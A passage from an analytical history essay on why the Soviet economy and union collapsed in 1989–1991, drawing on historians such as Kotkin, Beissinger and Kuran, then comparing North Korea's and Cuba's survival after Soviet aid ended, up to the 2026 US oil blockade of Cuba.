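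In March 1989 Soviet voters chose most of a new national legislature, the Congress of People's Deputies. Official organisations such as the Party and the trade unions filled a third of its 2,250 seats, and more than one candidate ran for many of the others. Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had dismissed as head of the Moscow Party, won about 89 per cent of the vote in the capital. Leningrad's regional Party leader stood unopposed and still lost, because most voters crossed out his name.

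These defeats had economic consequences because regional Party secretaries helped to keep the planned economy running. If a factory ran short of coal or railway wagons, the local secretary could telephone another manager and order him to help. In autumn 1988 Gorbachev had abolished most of the Party departments in Moscow that supervised industry. After the elections many local secretaries lacked the authority to arrange such help, and there was no market to supply the factories instead. The new deputies also had to please voters, who wanted higher pensions and cheap food, which made the deficit harder to cut.

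In March 1990 the Congress repealed the Party's constitutional monopoly on power. Until then the Party had controlled every union republic's government and could dismiss any leader who defied Moscow. Elections in the republics that spring produced leaders who owed their positions to local voters. The central government could still pass laws, but it had lost its main way of making the republics obey them.

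### The republics keep the taxes

The central government relied on the republics to collect much of its revenue. A republic that kept the money gained at the others' expense. Suppose a republic with 5 per cent of the Soviet economy withholds a billion roubles, and Gosbank creates a billion to replace them. If the resulting inflation spreads evenly, the republic bears about 50 million roubles of the cost. Even Russia, with about 60 per cent of the economy, would bear only about 600 million. Keller calls this free-riding, which a federal government can normally prevent because it can coerce its members.

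Russia paid for more than 55 per cent of central spending in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). That December its parliament, led by Yeltsin, voted to cut the contribution by more than four-fifths (Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev, Foe Resolve Budget Dispute*). Gorbachev accused Yeltsin of causing "the collapse not only of the economy but of the country". In January 1991 Yeltsin offered almost 80 billion roubles, about two-thirds of the previous year's payment (Los Angeles Times, 1991), and the two men soon agreed on a compromise.

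The compromise did not hold. Before the August 1991 coup, the republics passed on less than 40 per cent of the taxes due to the centre that year, and afterwards almost nothing. By late in the year, the central government had cut its forecast of 1991 revenue from 250 billion roubles to 113 billion. In November Russia stopped all its payments and took over what remained of the Soviet finance ministry (Wolf, Berengaut and colleagues, *Russian Federation*, 1992). At the end of that month, Gosbank's chairman said the bank had 3 billion roubles left, enough for a day or two of spending, according to Interfax (2021).

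Trade between the republics was breaking down too. In 1988 every republic except Russia sent between about a third and two-thirds of its output to other republics. By 1990 the rouble bought so little that the republics increasingly insisted on barter, and some set up border controls to keep food from leaving. A factory in Minsk that could not get parts from Kharkiv had to stop work even if both cities had the workers and machines they needed. This helps explain how output could fall much faster than it had during the long slowdown.

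### Who or what destroyed the economy

In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok treats the economy as central to the Soviet collapse and holds Gorbachev chiefly responsible. According to Whisenhunt's review, Zubok thinks Gorbachev started radical reforms he could not complete and failed to adjust as conditions changed. The order of events largely supports his account. The deficit and the excess money weakened the central government before the republics challenged it. But the worst of the fiscal crisis came in 1991, when the republics withheld taxes, so by then political conflict was driving the economic decline as much as the reverse.

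Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich collected the recollections of Soviet officials and economic advisers in *The Destruction of the Soviet Economic System* (1998). They argue that the planned economy was inefficient but stable, and that its own leaders destroyed it by dismantling the controls it depended on. The sharp rise in incomes after the enterprise law and the fall in output after the Party stopped managing industry both support this argument. Former planners had an interest in blaming the reformers, but the budget and wage figures independently support the same conclusion. The argument is weaker for the period before 1988, when the deficit more than tripled even though the old controls were still in place.

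The political scientist Steven Solnick compares the collapse to a bank run in *Stealing the State* (1998). An official who expects the state to survive has reason to protect its property, because his career depends on the state. Once he sees colleagues taking buildings and money without punishment, he has to take his share while there is something left. Solnick's best example is the Komsomol, the Party's youth organisation, whose officials turned its funds and privileges into private businesses. His theory explains why the collapse was so fast, and why officials who had spent their lives in the system did so little to save it. It explains less about how the run started, since officials began to take property on a large scale only after the laws of 1987 and 1988 had made it easier and safer.

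Chris Miller's *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016) asks why Gorbachev did not follow China, where the government let peasants farm for themselves and freed prices in stages while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. Miller finds that Soviet leaders knew about the Chinese reforms and that Gorbachev wanted to adopt some of them. Powerful lobbies in collective farming, heavy industry and the military resisted, and Gorbachev could not risk confronting them, so he bought them off with money the state did not have. Miller sees the political reforms as partly an attempt to break the lobbies' power.

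Miller's account explains why the government could not close the deficit better than it explains why the deficit opened. The growth of subsidies and the investment drive of 1986 and 1987 both fit the account. But the lobbies were not all-powerful, since Gorbachev made large cuts in the army from 1989. Nor did they force him to cut vodka production or let workers elect their managers. The government also feared raising food prices as much because of ordinary shoppers as because of organised interests.

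### The choice of Gorbachev

Konstantin Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, the third Soviet leader to die in less than two and a half years. The Politburo chose Gorbachev the next day. Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister, nominated him, and nobody proposed anyone else. At 54 he was the Politburo's youngest full member, and his colleagues did not want another leader who would soon die in office.

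Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov had also seemed possible successors to Chernenko. Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow Party, stood for continuity with Brezhnev and Chernenko. Romanov, who was 62 and oversaw the defence industry, favoured strict discipline and a strong military. Neither had much support by March 1985. Not all of Gorbachev's backers were radicals. Yegor Ligachev, who helped to organise his election, wanted order and less corruption, and became the main advocate of the anti-alcohol campaign. Ryzhkov wanted to improve planning and have the state change prices cautiously.

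When the Politburo chose Gorbachev, it expected an energetic leader who would continue Yuri Andropov's attempt to revive the economy with tighter discipline. Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that no other member would have gone nearly as far in political reform. This is hard to dispute, since Ligachev and Ryzhkov both came to oppose important parts of Gorbachev's programme, and neither had shown any wish for contested national elections.

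A more orthodox leader could probably have kept the system going for some time. Saborido's *¿Muerte natural o asesinato?* (2007) quotes with approval the historian Stephen Kotkin, who points out that the country had full employment, low foreign debt and an excellent credit rating, and suffered no serious civil disorder until it began to reform. Without the alcohol campaign and the rise in spending, the 1987 deficit would have been roughly 4 per cent of GDP instead of 8.4 per cent, even with cheaper oil. A government that still controlled wages and the press could have managed the smaller deficit by cutting investment or imports.

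Any estimate of how long this would have lasted is a guess, but nothing in the figures for 1985 suggests that the state had only six years left. Another ten years seems likely, and twenty is plausible. After that, much would have depended on oil, which paid for grain imports and whose production began to fall in 1989. Living standards might have stagnated or declined, and a later leader would have faced the same choice in worse conditions.

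### What the Western lead explains

The West's greater wealth gave the Politburo a reason to want change. Soviet leaders might have accepted slow growth more easily if the West had not been richer.

The American lead in output per head explains the timing of the reforms less well. Saborido cites Angus Maddison's estimates that output per head grew by 0.7 per cent a year in the Soviet Union between 1973 and 1985, and by 1.7 per cent in the United States. At those rates, American output per head rose by about 13 per cent relative to the Soviet level over the twelve years, too gradual a change to force a decision in any particular year. The Politburo chose Gorbachev, a younger man, in 1985 because its older members were dying.

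The lead explains even less about the form reform took. Gorbachev looked more to Lenin than to Western economists, and elected managers were a socialist idea. The government kept prices fixed because it feared how its own people would react to changing them. A Politburo just as worried about the United States could have freed prices before wages, as some Soviet economists wanted, or kept the Party's monopoly while it experimented with markets. It could also have tightened discipline and waited, as Andropov had.

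## Why force was withheld and the union broke up, 1989 to 1991

By 1989 Gorbachev's government was losing control of its budget and voters had humiliated the Party, but the government still had the KGB and about four million soldiers. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks against revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. By Western estimates, the Soviet economy was smaller relative to America's in the 1950s than in the early 1980s, so relative economic weakness alone cannot explain why Gorbachev withheld force.

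### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kramer's *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* reports that in spring 1989, at Gorbachev's request, the Politburo decided not to intervene militarily in Eastern Europe whatever happened to the Communist governments there. The Politburo kept the decision secret even from those governments, for fear of demoralising them. Savranskaya's *The Logic of 1989* finds no sign in Soviet documents or hard-liners' memoirs that anyone senior ever proposed using force. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote of pressure to repeat the interventions of 1956 and 1968, but this seems to have consisted mainly of warnings about what would follow if Eastern Europe were "lost".

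Historians disagree about when Gorbachev ruled out force. He later claimed to have told the East European leaders in March 1985 that the Soviet Union would no longer rescue them. Kramer obtained the transcripts of that meeting in 2010 and found that they contradict this claim. Savranskaya points to a Politburo meeting on 3 July 1986, when Gorbachev said that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia "will not work". Kramer cites notes of the same meeting as evidence that Gorbachev was not proposing to let a Communist government collapse. Either reading is possible, because no such government was in danger in 1986, and Gorbachev could have disliked invasions without having decided what he would do if the alternative were defeat.

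By early 1989 Gorbachev had to decide whether to use force to keep control of Eastern Europe. He acknowledged on 21 January that East European countries might break away, according to Politburo notes published by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. In February the Party's International Department thought that repeating the invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968 would have "unacceptable consequences". The Bogomolov Institute, which studied the socialist countries, warned that same month that intervening on behalf of isolated conservatives would end perestroika and destroy foreign trust without saving the conservatives' system. According to RRCHNM, the institute instead suggested "Finlandization", in which the East Europeans would, like Finland, govern themselves but defer to Moscow on foreign policy.

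Western wealth gave Gorbachev a reason to withhold force, because he wanted Western technology and a calmer Europe in which he could spend less on the army. Western restraint mattered too. In September 1989 Margaret Thatcher gave him a message from President George Bush that the United States would do nothing to threaten Soviet security. But the Bogomolov Institute's first objection to force was that it would end perestroika, so a leader with no reforms to protect would have had less to lose by sending tanks.

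In March the Hungarian prime minister had told Gorbachev he would remove the electronic defences on Hungary's western border. Gorbachev replied only that the Soviet Union was opening its own borders too. East Germans began leaving through Hungary, and in October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. The East German leaders knew Soviet troops would not help them, and decided not to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, partly by accident. The Soviet Politburo had spent that day discussing the Baltic republics and the economy, and it did not call a special session about Berlin.

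### Why the collapse surprised everyone

Many East Europeans had disliked their governments for decades, so dislike cannot explain why the governments fell within months of one another. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published shortly before they fell, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) offers a possible explanation. He argues that people who want change hide their views while the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem secure even when most citizens privately want it gone.

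The idea builds on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's analysis of how riots grow (Granovetter 1978). He gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. The table applies this to ten people deciding whether to join a protest.

| Situation | Thresholds | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Six people become much more discontented | 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
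| One person becomes slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The same, but nine people also fear soldiers | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 |

At first, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. If one person's threshold falls from 2 to 1, that person joins, which makes two protesters. The person whose threshold is still 2 then joins, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

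In the second row, the average threshold falls to 2.5 but the number of protesters stays the same. A richer neighbour could therefore make a population much more discontented without producing any more protesters, and then a trivial event could bring everyone out. In the last row, fear of soldiers raises nine thresholds by 1 and the first protester is alone again, which shows why Soviet restraint mattered so much.

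Nobody can see these thresholds, because the secret police hear only what people dare to say and citizens underestimate how many of their neighbours agree with them. After a revolution, hidden grievances come out and latecomers have good reason to claim they were always opponents, so the revolution looks inevitable. In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State*, Beissinger thinks that if Western experts had been polled in 1987, almost all would have called a Soviet break-up highly unlikely or impossible. The model cannot forecast the next collapse, because almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds.

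Legitimacy, the belief that a government has a right to rule, keeps thresholds for joining a protest high because people who believe in the system will not join even a safe one. A government that has lost legitimacy can survive on fear for a long time, as long as people expect the soldiers to obey.

### Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius

Inside the Soviet Union, Moscow did use force against nationalists. On 9 April 1989 soldiers used gas and sharpened spades to break up a demonstration for independence in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, and about twenty people died. Georgia's Party leader had asked for troops, and senior officials in Moscow had met and agreed to send them while Gorbachev was returning from Britain. Gorbachev said he had wanted a political settlement. The new Soviet parliament set up a commission to investigate, which had not happened after any earlier crackdown.

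The decision to use force in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, is easier to trace. In January 1990 mobs there killed dozens of Armenians, while the Azerbaijani Popular Front was taking over local government. Gorbachev signed a decree imposing a state of emergency, and troops entered the city on the night of 19 January, after the worst attacks on Armenians were over. The troops killed more than 130 people. A few days later Yazov, the defence minister, said publicly that the army had acted to stop the Popular Front from taking power. The army succeeded, and Azerbaijan's Communist leaders stayed in office until after the Soviet Union dissolved.

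Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Gorbachev first tried an economic blockade, then in January 1991 demanded that the republic restore the Soviet constitution. On 13 January soldiers and KGB special forces seized the television tower in Vilnius, and fourteen civilians died. Crowds surrounded the parliament, which the troops did not attack. Gorbachev denied ordering the assault, and no written order from him has surfaced. He could have imposed direct rule from Moscow, as his hard-line ministers wanted, but he would have lost his remaining liberal support and probably Western aid.

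The political scientist Mark Beissinger thinks repression could easily have stopped the nationalists in 1988 and early 1989. The deaths in Tbilisi then made any use of the army controversial, and repeated deployments to trouble spots exhausted the troops (Beissinger, *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, 2009). Gorbachev's later crackdowns may have been his worst option, because they were violent enough to anger people but ended too soon to frighten most of them. Officers also learned that politicians might disown them after a crackdown.

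### How revolt spread between republics

Beissinger has the best data on what people protested about. According to *Bordercrossing Books* (2013), he used press reports to catalogue 6,663 demonstrations and 2,177 outbreaks of mass violence between January 1987 and December 1992. Demonstrations with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many participants. The gap between nationalist and economic demands was even larger, although living standards were falling sharply. Newspapers may have missed small protests over wages or food, but probably not enough to account for differences this large.

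These figures count against the view that Western prosperity broke up the union by example. People resented the empty shops, and coal miners went on strike in 1989, but national causes drew by far the largest crowds. In February 1988 as many as a million people demonstrated in Yerevan, the Armenian capital, over Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan.

Success in one republic encouraged people in others. That summer, popular fronts in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began to demand sovereignty, meaning that their laws should override Moscow's. They sent pamphlets, advice and organisers to other republics, partly to protect themselves, because Moscow could have crushed three small republics much more easily than a dozen at once. In August 1989 up to a million people formed a human chain across the Baltic republics. East Europeans could see that Moscow had tolerated this, and their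 revolutions then encouraged Ukrainians. At one demonstration Ukrainian nationalists carried banners listing the peoples who had rejected Communism, followed by "The next word is ours".

Under the federal structure, each union republic already had borders, a parliament and ministries, so after the elections of 1990 these nationalist movements could take over a government without having to build one. Local Communists could also change sides and keep their jobs. Leonid Kravchuk, a senior propaganda official in Ukraine, had fiercely opposed the nationalists, but during 1990 he took up the cause of sovereignty. Beissinger doubts that officials like him would have considered doing so if other republics had not gone first.

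The fifteen successor states are the fifteen former union republics. Chechnya also declared independence in 1991, but it was only an autonomous area within Russia. No major government recognised it, and Russia later fought two wars to keep it.

Russia's behaviour was decisive, because Russians made up half the Soviet population and most of the officer corps. In June 1990 the Russian parliament, led by Yeltsin, declared its own sovereignty. A Politburo member remarked, "To make Russia sovereign is the golden daydream of the Balts". Many Russians had come to see themselves as victims of the Soviet state. Liberals allied with the other republics against it, and striking workers blamed it for shortages. Conservatives could not agree on whether to defend Communism. In Yugoslavia, where Serbs were much more committed to holding the federation together, the break-up led to war.

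### The coup of August 1991

In the spring and summer of 1991, Gorbachev negotiated a treaty to turn the Soviet Union into a much looser federation. Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were due to sign it on 20 August. The KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had secretly recorded Gorbachev and Yeltsin discussing which hard-liners to dismiss, including Kryuchkov himself. On 18 August Kryuchkov, Yazov and other senior officials confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they announced a state of emergency and sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow.

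The plotters did not arrest Yeltsin, by then the elected president of Russia, so he was able to reach the Russian parliament building, where thousands of supporters put up barricades. The plotters could storm the building, negotiate, or wait for the crowd to go home. On 20 August Kryuchkov, Yazov and the interior minister, Boris Pugo, decided to storm it that night with KGB special forces, paratroopers and tanks.

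The officers who would have led the attack on the parliament went to look at the crowd. Two special forces commanders advised the KGB's deputy chairman to call off the attack, warning that there would be bloodshed. General Alexander Lebed of the paratroopers secretly told the defenders when to expect the assault, with the consent of his superior, Pavel Grachev. At about one in the morning, three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles near the parliament. The special forces never moved, and Yazov ordered the army out of Moscow.

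Most of the evidence about the officers' motives comes from their own later testimony, given when it was an advantage to have been on Yeltsin's side. Other witnesses have questioned the claim by the commander of the KGB's Alpha unit that he disobeyed an order to arrest Yeltsin. Beissinger notes that most of the officers commanding key units in August had already helped to put down nationalist unrest, which is a more reliable clue to their motives. They knew what such operations did to their men, and now they faced a crowd of fellow Russians.

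Officers, like protesters, can wait to act until enough others have done so. A general may go to prison if he attacks while the others hold back or refuses while they obey, so each has reason to see what the others do first. Yazov's hesitation made it safer for everyone below him to refuse.

### Kotkin on the elite

For Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the central puzzle of the Soviet collapse is why an elite with such enormous forces did so little to defend itself. He argues that it had lost the will. Socialism had promised to outdo capitalism, and the West's long post-war boom made that promise look hopeless. Gorbachev then tried to revive the original ideals, but he undermined the Party machine that held the country together. Many officials, as Solnick also found, preferred to take state property rather than defend the state.

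The Western lead most plausibly contributed to the collapse in the way Kotkin argues. There is some direct evidence that people close to Gorbachev had lost faith in socialism. In notes from autumn 1989, published by the Wilson Center, his adviser Chernyaev described the dismantling of socialism around the world and added, "Perhaps it is inevitable and good".

But Chernyaev was unusually liberal, and the men who launched the coup still wanted to save the union. The argument also risks being circular if the only evidence that an elite lacked will is that it did not shoot. Gorbachev gave no order to use force in Eastern Europe, partly because he doubted the old system. In Moscow two years later, three ministers wanted to attack but could not count on their officers. The officers' reluctance probably had more to do with what had happened in Tbilisi and Vilnius, and with the crowd outside the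 parliament, than with American living standards.

### Ukraine's two votes

The failed coup destroyed what authority the central government had left. In March 1991 Gorbachev had held a referendum on preserving the Soviet Union as a renewed federation of equal, sovereign republics. Six republics boycotted it, but in the other nine more than three-quarters of voters said yes. In Ukraine the figure was about 70 per cent. On 1 December, over 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters supported independence, with majorities even in the heavily Russian east and in Crimea.

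The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the March question promised sovereignty as well as union. On a second question that day, about 80 per cent of Ukrainian voters agreed that their republic should join a union only on the terms of its own declaration of sovereignty. By December the union had largely broken up. Ukraine's parliament had declared independence three days after the coup failed, and Kravchuk, who was running for president, now campaigned for independence.

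Hidden preferences cannot explain much of the swing, since the March vote was also by secret ballot. Many Ukrainians seem to have really changed their minds once independence looked possible and the union looked dangerous and bankrupt. Kuran's model takes people's private wishes as given, but Beissinger is right that the events themselves changed what people wanted.

Ukraine's vote made any kind of union very hard to save. Yeltsin did not want to stay in one without Ukraine, and a week after the vote he, Kravchuk and the leader of Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ended.

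### What Washington wanted

The American government had not been trying to break up the union. On 1 August 1991 President Bush told the Ukrainian parliament in Kyiv that he would keep the strongest possible relationship with Gorbachev's government. He praised the proposed union treaty and warned that Americans would not help those who promoted "suicidal nationalism based upon ethnic hatred". The *New York Times* columnist William Safire called it the "Chicken Kiev" speech.

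Bush feared that the Soviet Union would break up violently, as Yugoslavia was doing that summer, and that several new governments would end up with nuclear weapons. The Baltic republics were an exception, because the United States had never recognised their annexation in 1940. Some officials disagreed, notably his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, who was readier to see the union dissolve. By late November Bush had accepted that Ukraine would leave, but he was reacting to events that Ukrainians and Russians had set in motion.

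### Why the arsenal did not save the state

In 1991 the Soviet Union had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads, but they could deter only an attack and could not stop Lithuania from leaving the union. No one could have believed a threat to use them on Vilnius, because a strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and Russian civilians and spread fallout over land that Moscow claimed as its own. Only troops and police could have kept the republics in the union, and the government no longer trusted them.

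The arsenal even gave America a reason to support the central government, because Washington preferred one nuclear state to several.

The coup showed that control over nuclear weapons could still fail. Three briefcases connected the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to the nuclear command system. On the afternoon of 18 August, the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications, including his link to that system, and the next day they had his briefcase returned to Moscow. For about three days Gorbachev, still the legal head of state, could neither order nor veto a launch. In a memoir that is hardly impartial, the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, later wrote that he and the heads of the navy and the missile forces had told Yazov they would not obey a launch order. There is no sign that the plotters considered using the weapons.

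The treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July had taken nine years to negotiate. There was no time to do the same for thousands of short-range ones, which were smaller, easier to steal and scattered across the republics. Bush responded to the danger on 27 September by announcing that America would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev made similar promises on 5 October. Neither side had to wait for a treaty or inspections, and by May 1992 all the Soviet short-range warheads were back in Russia.

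The warheads on long-range missiles took longer to remove. About 1,900 were in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and a smaller number in Belarus. In November 1991 Congress passed a bill by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping the Soviet Union transport, store and dismantle nuclear weapons. The three republics agreed to give up their warheads, and the last ones reached Russia in November 1996. Making this peaceful collapse reasonably safe took five years of American money and diplomacy and the cooperation of four new governments.

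### How near it came to violence

A Soviet invasion of Eastern Europe was fairly unlikely while Gorbachev was in charge. Kramer thinks Gorbachev would have faced an intractable problem if crowds in Poland or East Germany had turned violently on the Soviet troops stationed there, as Hungarians had in 1956. East Germany's leaders could also have ordered their police to fire on protesters in Leipzig. In Romania the government did fight back, and about a thousand people died by the end of 1989.

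In August 1991 Moscow came within hours of a massacre, which was avoided because a few commanders stalled. An assault could well have succeeded, but it is much less certain that the plotters could then have governed, since they had no plan for the economy and several republics had in effect already left the union. Civil war among the holders of nuclear weapons was a real possibility.

Another dangerous moment came a few days after the coup, when Ukraine declared independence. Yeltsin's spokesman announced that Russia reserved the right to reopen the question of its borders with republics that left, and he named Crimea and the Donbas as areas of concern. Ukrainians were alarmed, and Yeltsin sent a delegation to Kyiv, which confirmed the existing borders within two days. A Russian president who wanted to rally nationalists could have pressed the claim instead, while the Soviet army was still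 stationed on both sides of the border. Vladimir Putin revived the claim in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

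## North Korea and Cuba after Soviet aid ended

People who think a country can prevail over a nuclear rival by outgrowing its economy cite the Soviet Union because it collapsed. Choosing an example by its outcome makes the supposed cause look stronger than it is. A doctor who studied only patients who died would conclude that every symptom they shared was fatal, even those that most survivors also had. Finding out whether falling far behind a rich rival ends communist rule also requires studying communist states that fell behind and did not collapse.

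Five communist governments outlasted the Soviet one: China, Cuba, North Korea, Laos and Vietnam. All five countries were poorer than the Soviet Union in 1989. North Korea and Cuba are the hardest cases for the claim, because both lost Soviet aid, reformed little and had a far richer rival nearby.

### North Korea's lost contest with the South

Income per head was roughly equal in the two Koreas around 1970. South Korean official estimates put the South's at about five times the North's in 1990 and about 29 times in 2024. These figures are rough because the statisticians value North Korean output at South Korean prices, but even if the true ratio in 2024 were half as large, the South's income per head would be over 14 times the North's. To get from equality to 29 times in 54 years, the South's income per head had to grow on average over 6 per cent a year faster than the North's. The West never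 had such a growth lead over the Soviet Union. In the mid-1980s American output per head was only two to three times the Soviet level.

The Soviet Union had sold North Korea oil and other goods on easy terms until it began to demand hard currency in 1990 and 1991. By 1993 imports from Russia were about a tenth of their late-1980s level. North Korean farms depended on chemical fertiliser and electric pumps, so harvests shrank, and floods in 1995 made the shortage worse. Most people in cities relied on state rations, which dwindled. The famine killed more than 1 million of the country's roughly 22 million people, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center.

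North Korea still kept about a million soldiers. American officials have estimated that it spent 20 to 25 percent of its output on defence, compared with a percentage in the low or middle teens for the Soviet Union.

North Korea had been producing plutonium since the 1980s. In 1994 it agreed to freeze the programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but the agreement broke down and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It first tested a bomb in 2006, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. The famine was over by about 1998, well before the first bomb test, so nuclear weapons can't explain how the regime survived its worst years. Invaders already faced the prospect of heavy casualties from artillery within range of Seoul, and China had fought for North Korea once before.

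### How the Kim family kept control

Many Americans expected the North Korean regime to fall. In *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, Byman and Lind recall that a team of government and outside experts predicted it would collapse within five years, and that in 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, described the country as "teetering on the edge of economic collapse".

The regime protects itself first by isolating its people. Legal radios receive only state stations, and people need permits to travel within the country. North Koreans therefore have trouble learning how others live or what their neighbours think. In Kuran's model of hidden discontent, this ignorance keeps protests from starting. The police may also punish a dissident's relatives, which makes even very discontented people hesitate. In 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that political prison camps held between 80,000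 and 120,000 people. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* adds that the government restricts emigration more than almost any other autocracy, runs propaganda campaigns against those who escape, and deters them from organising abroad.

As a second defence, the leadership grades families by their supposed loyalty and reserves homes in Pyongyang, good jobs and imported luxuries for those at the top. During the famine it protected the capital and the army while food deliveries to the north-east stopped. Several security agencies watch the army and one another, so officers planning a coup would find it hard to trust anyone.

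South Korea's wealth may strengthen the North Korean elite's loyalty to the regime. If the North collapsed, the South would probably absorb it, and senior officials could lose their positions and face trial. Soviet officials had better prospects, since many could hope to run a republic or own a factory.

The North Korean regime's control has never been complete. During the famine, people survived by trading privately. In 2009 the government tried to curb the markets by replacing the currency and limiting how much old money people could exchange. This wiped out savings, and people protested. The government relaxed some restrictions and stayed in power.

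The third defence is China, which supplied food and fuel in the 1990s and sent many refugees back. In most recent years China has accounted for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade. Beijing fears a mass influx of refugees and a united Korea allied with the United States. Without Chinese help the regime might well have fallen, so its survival doesn't show that repression alone would have been enough.

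*Saving Socialism* (2026) uses North Korean newspapers, speeches and textbooks to trace the lessons Pyongyang drew from the Soviet collapse. The leadership resolved to tighten ideological control, put the army ahead of the working class, and rely on its own nuclear weapons instead of a foreign ally's. It also presented hereditary succession as the way to avoid the leadership struggles of other communist states. These sources show what the leadership wanted people to believe, and both the succession plan and the nuclear programme predated the Soviet collapse. But hereditary succession probably did help prevent a leader like Gorbachev from coming to power in North Korea. Because Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un each inherited power from his father, neither could attack the past without weakening his own claim to rule.

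### Cuba without Soviet oil

Cuban output fell by about 35 per cent between 1989 and 1993, according to official figures, while Soviet output fell by roughly 18 per cent in the Soviet Union's last two years. Cuba had sold sugar to the Soviet bloc at generous prices and received nearly all its oil in return. When that trade ended, Cuba's imports dropped by about three-quarters. American output per head was already some eight times Cuba's in 1990, on Maddison's estimates.

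Fidel Castro called the emergency the "Special Period". The government extended rationing, replaced tractors with oxen and imported bicycles from China. In 1993 it let Cubans hold dollars, which brought in money from relatives abroad. That year it also allowed self-employment in listed trades and turned most state farms into cooperatives. Farmers' markets followed in 1994, and foreign companies built hotels. Castro kept control of the press, allowed no rival party and withdrew some of the economic concessions once the worst had passed.

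Emigration also relieved pressure on the Cuban government. After a riot in Havana in August 1994, Castro stopped preventing people from leaving by sea, and more than 30,000 left within weeks. Many of them were probably among those most likely to start another protest. By contrast, the flight of East Germans in 1989 exposed their government's weakness.

Cuba gained a new patron in 1999, when Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela. Chávez sent Cuba cheap oil in exchange for doctors and security personnel. According to The Week's *Why Cuba is under siege*, Venezuela and Mexico supplied three-quarters of Cuba's oil imports until 2026.

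### The American oil blockade of 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, and Washington made Venezuela stop supplying Cuba. The next day, according to The Insider's *Trump’s man in Havana?*, President Trump said of the Cuban government, "I think it's just going to fall. I don't think we need any action".

On 29 January Trump signed an order that allowed tariffs on countries selling fuel to Cuba, and Mexico stopped its shipments too. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *U.S. state secretary is lying in denying fuel blockade against Cuba* (2026) that Cuba had received one oil delivery by 20 June, about 100,000 tonnes from Russia. Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels a day, so the delivery was roughly a week's supply. By mid-year Havana had at most two hours of electricity a day. Daily Sabah's *Cuba at the breaking point, or the bargaining table?*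 cites a forecast by *The Economist* that Cuba's economy would shrink by 7.2 per cent in 2026.

Cuba was in serious trouble before the blockade. The Rio Times' *Cuba’s Leader Says US Embargo Costs Lives* (2026) cites health ministry figures showing that infant deaths per 1,000 births rose from 4.9 in 2020 to 7.1 in 2024 and 9.9 in 2025. The entire national grid failed in October 2024, and much of the emigration that has removed an estimated fifth of the population since 2021 also preceded the blockade. Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s ‘Maximum Pressure’ Campaign on Cuba, Explained* blames long-standing structural faults and underinvestment in energy, which American sanctions made worse. Cuba was not solely responsible for the earlier decline, because the American trade embargo dates from the early 1960s and Trump tightened sanctions in 2025.

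Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has said that Cuba's blackouts "have nothing to do with us", which is hard to believe because the country lost most of its imported oil in January. *La coartada de la “válvula de escape”* (2026), an article in the Cuban state outlet Cubadebate, quotes his remark in August that Cuba had no escape valves left, and accuses Washington of suffocating the economy and then blaming it for not working. The accusation serves the Cuban government's interests and omits its failures, but Rubio's remark about escape valves does describe American policy. Emigration and foreign patrons had helped Cuba through earlier crises, and Washington was trying to close off such relief.

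The pressure has won some concessions. Cuba promised to release 51 prisoners and let emigrants invest, and it approved a series of free-market reforms. But ABC News' *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (2026) reported on 30 June that negotiations had stalled. Among other things, the US had demanded that President Miguel Díaz-Canel leave office. In November Trump said he would "certainly consider" a short military operation, and Díaz-Canel announced wartime preparations the next day, according to The Rio Times' *Trump Puts a Timeline on Cuba Action*. At the start of December Díaz-Canel was still president and Trump had not authorised an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump weighing military operation against Cuba involving thousands of troops*.

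Cuba's government therefore survived the loss of Soviet aid, but it is too early to say whether it will survive the loss of Venezuelan oil. If it falls now, a blockade and the threat of invasion will have been major causes. American wealth matters here mainly as a means of coercion, since Mexico feared tariffs because it sells so much to the United States. Cuba has no nuclear weapons, and using force to cut off supplies would be far more dangerous against a country that has them.

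### Levitsky and Way on revolutionary regimes

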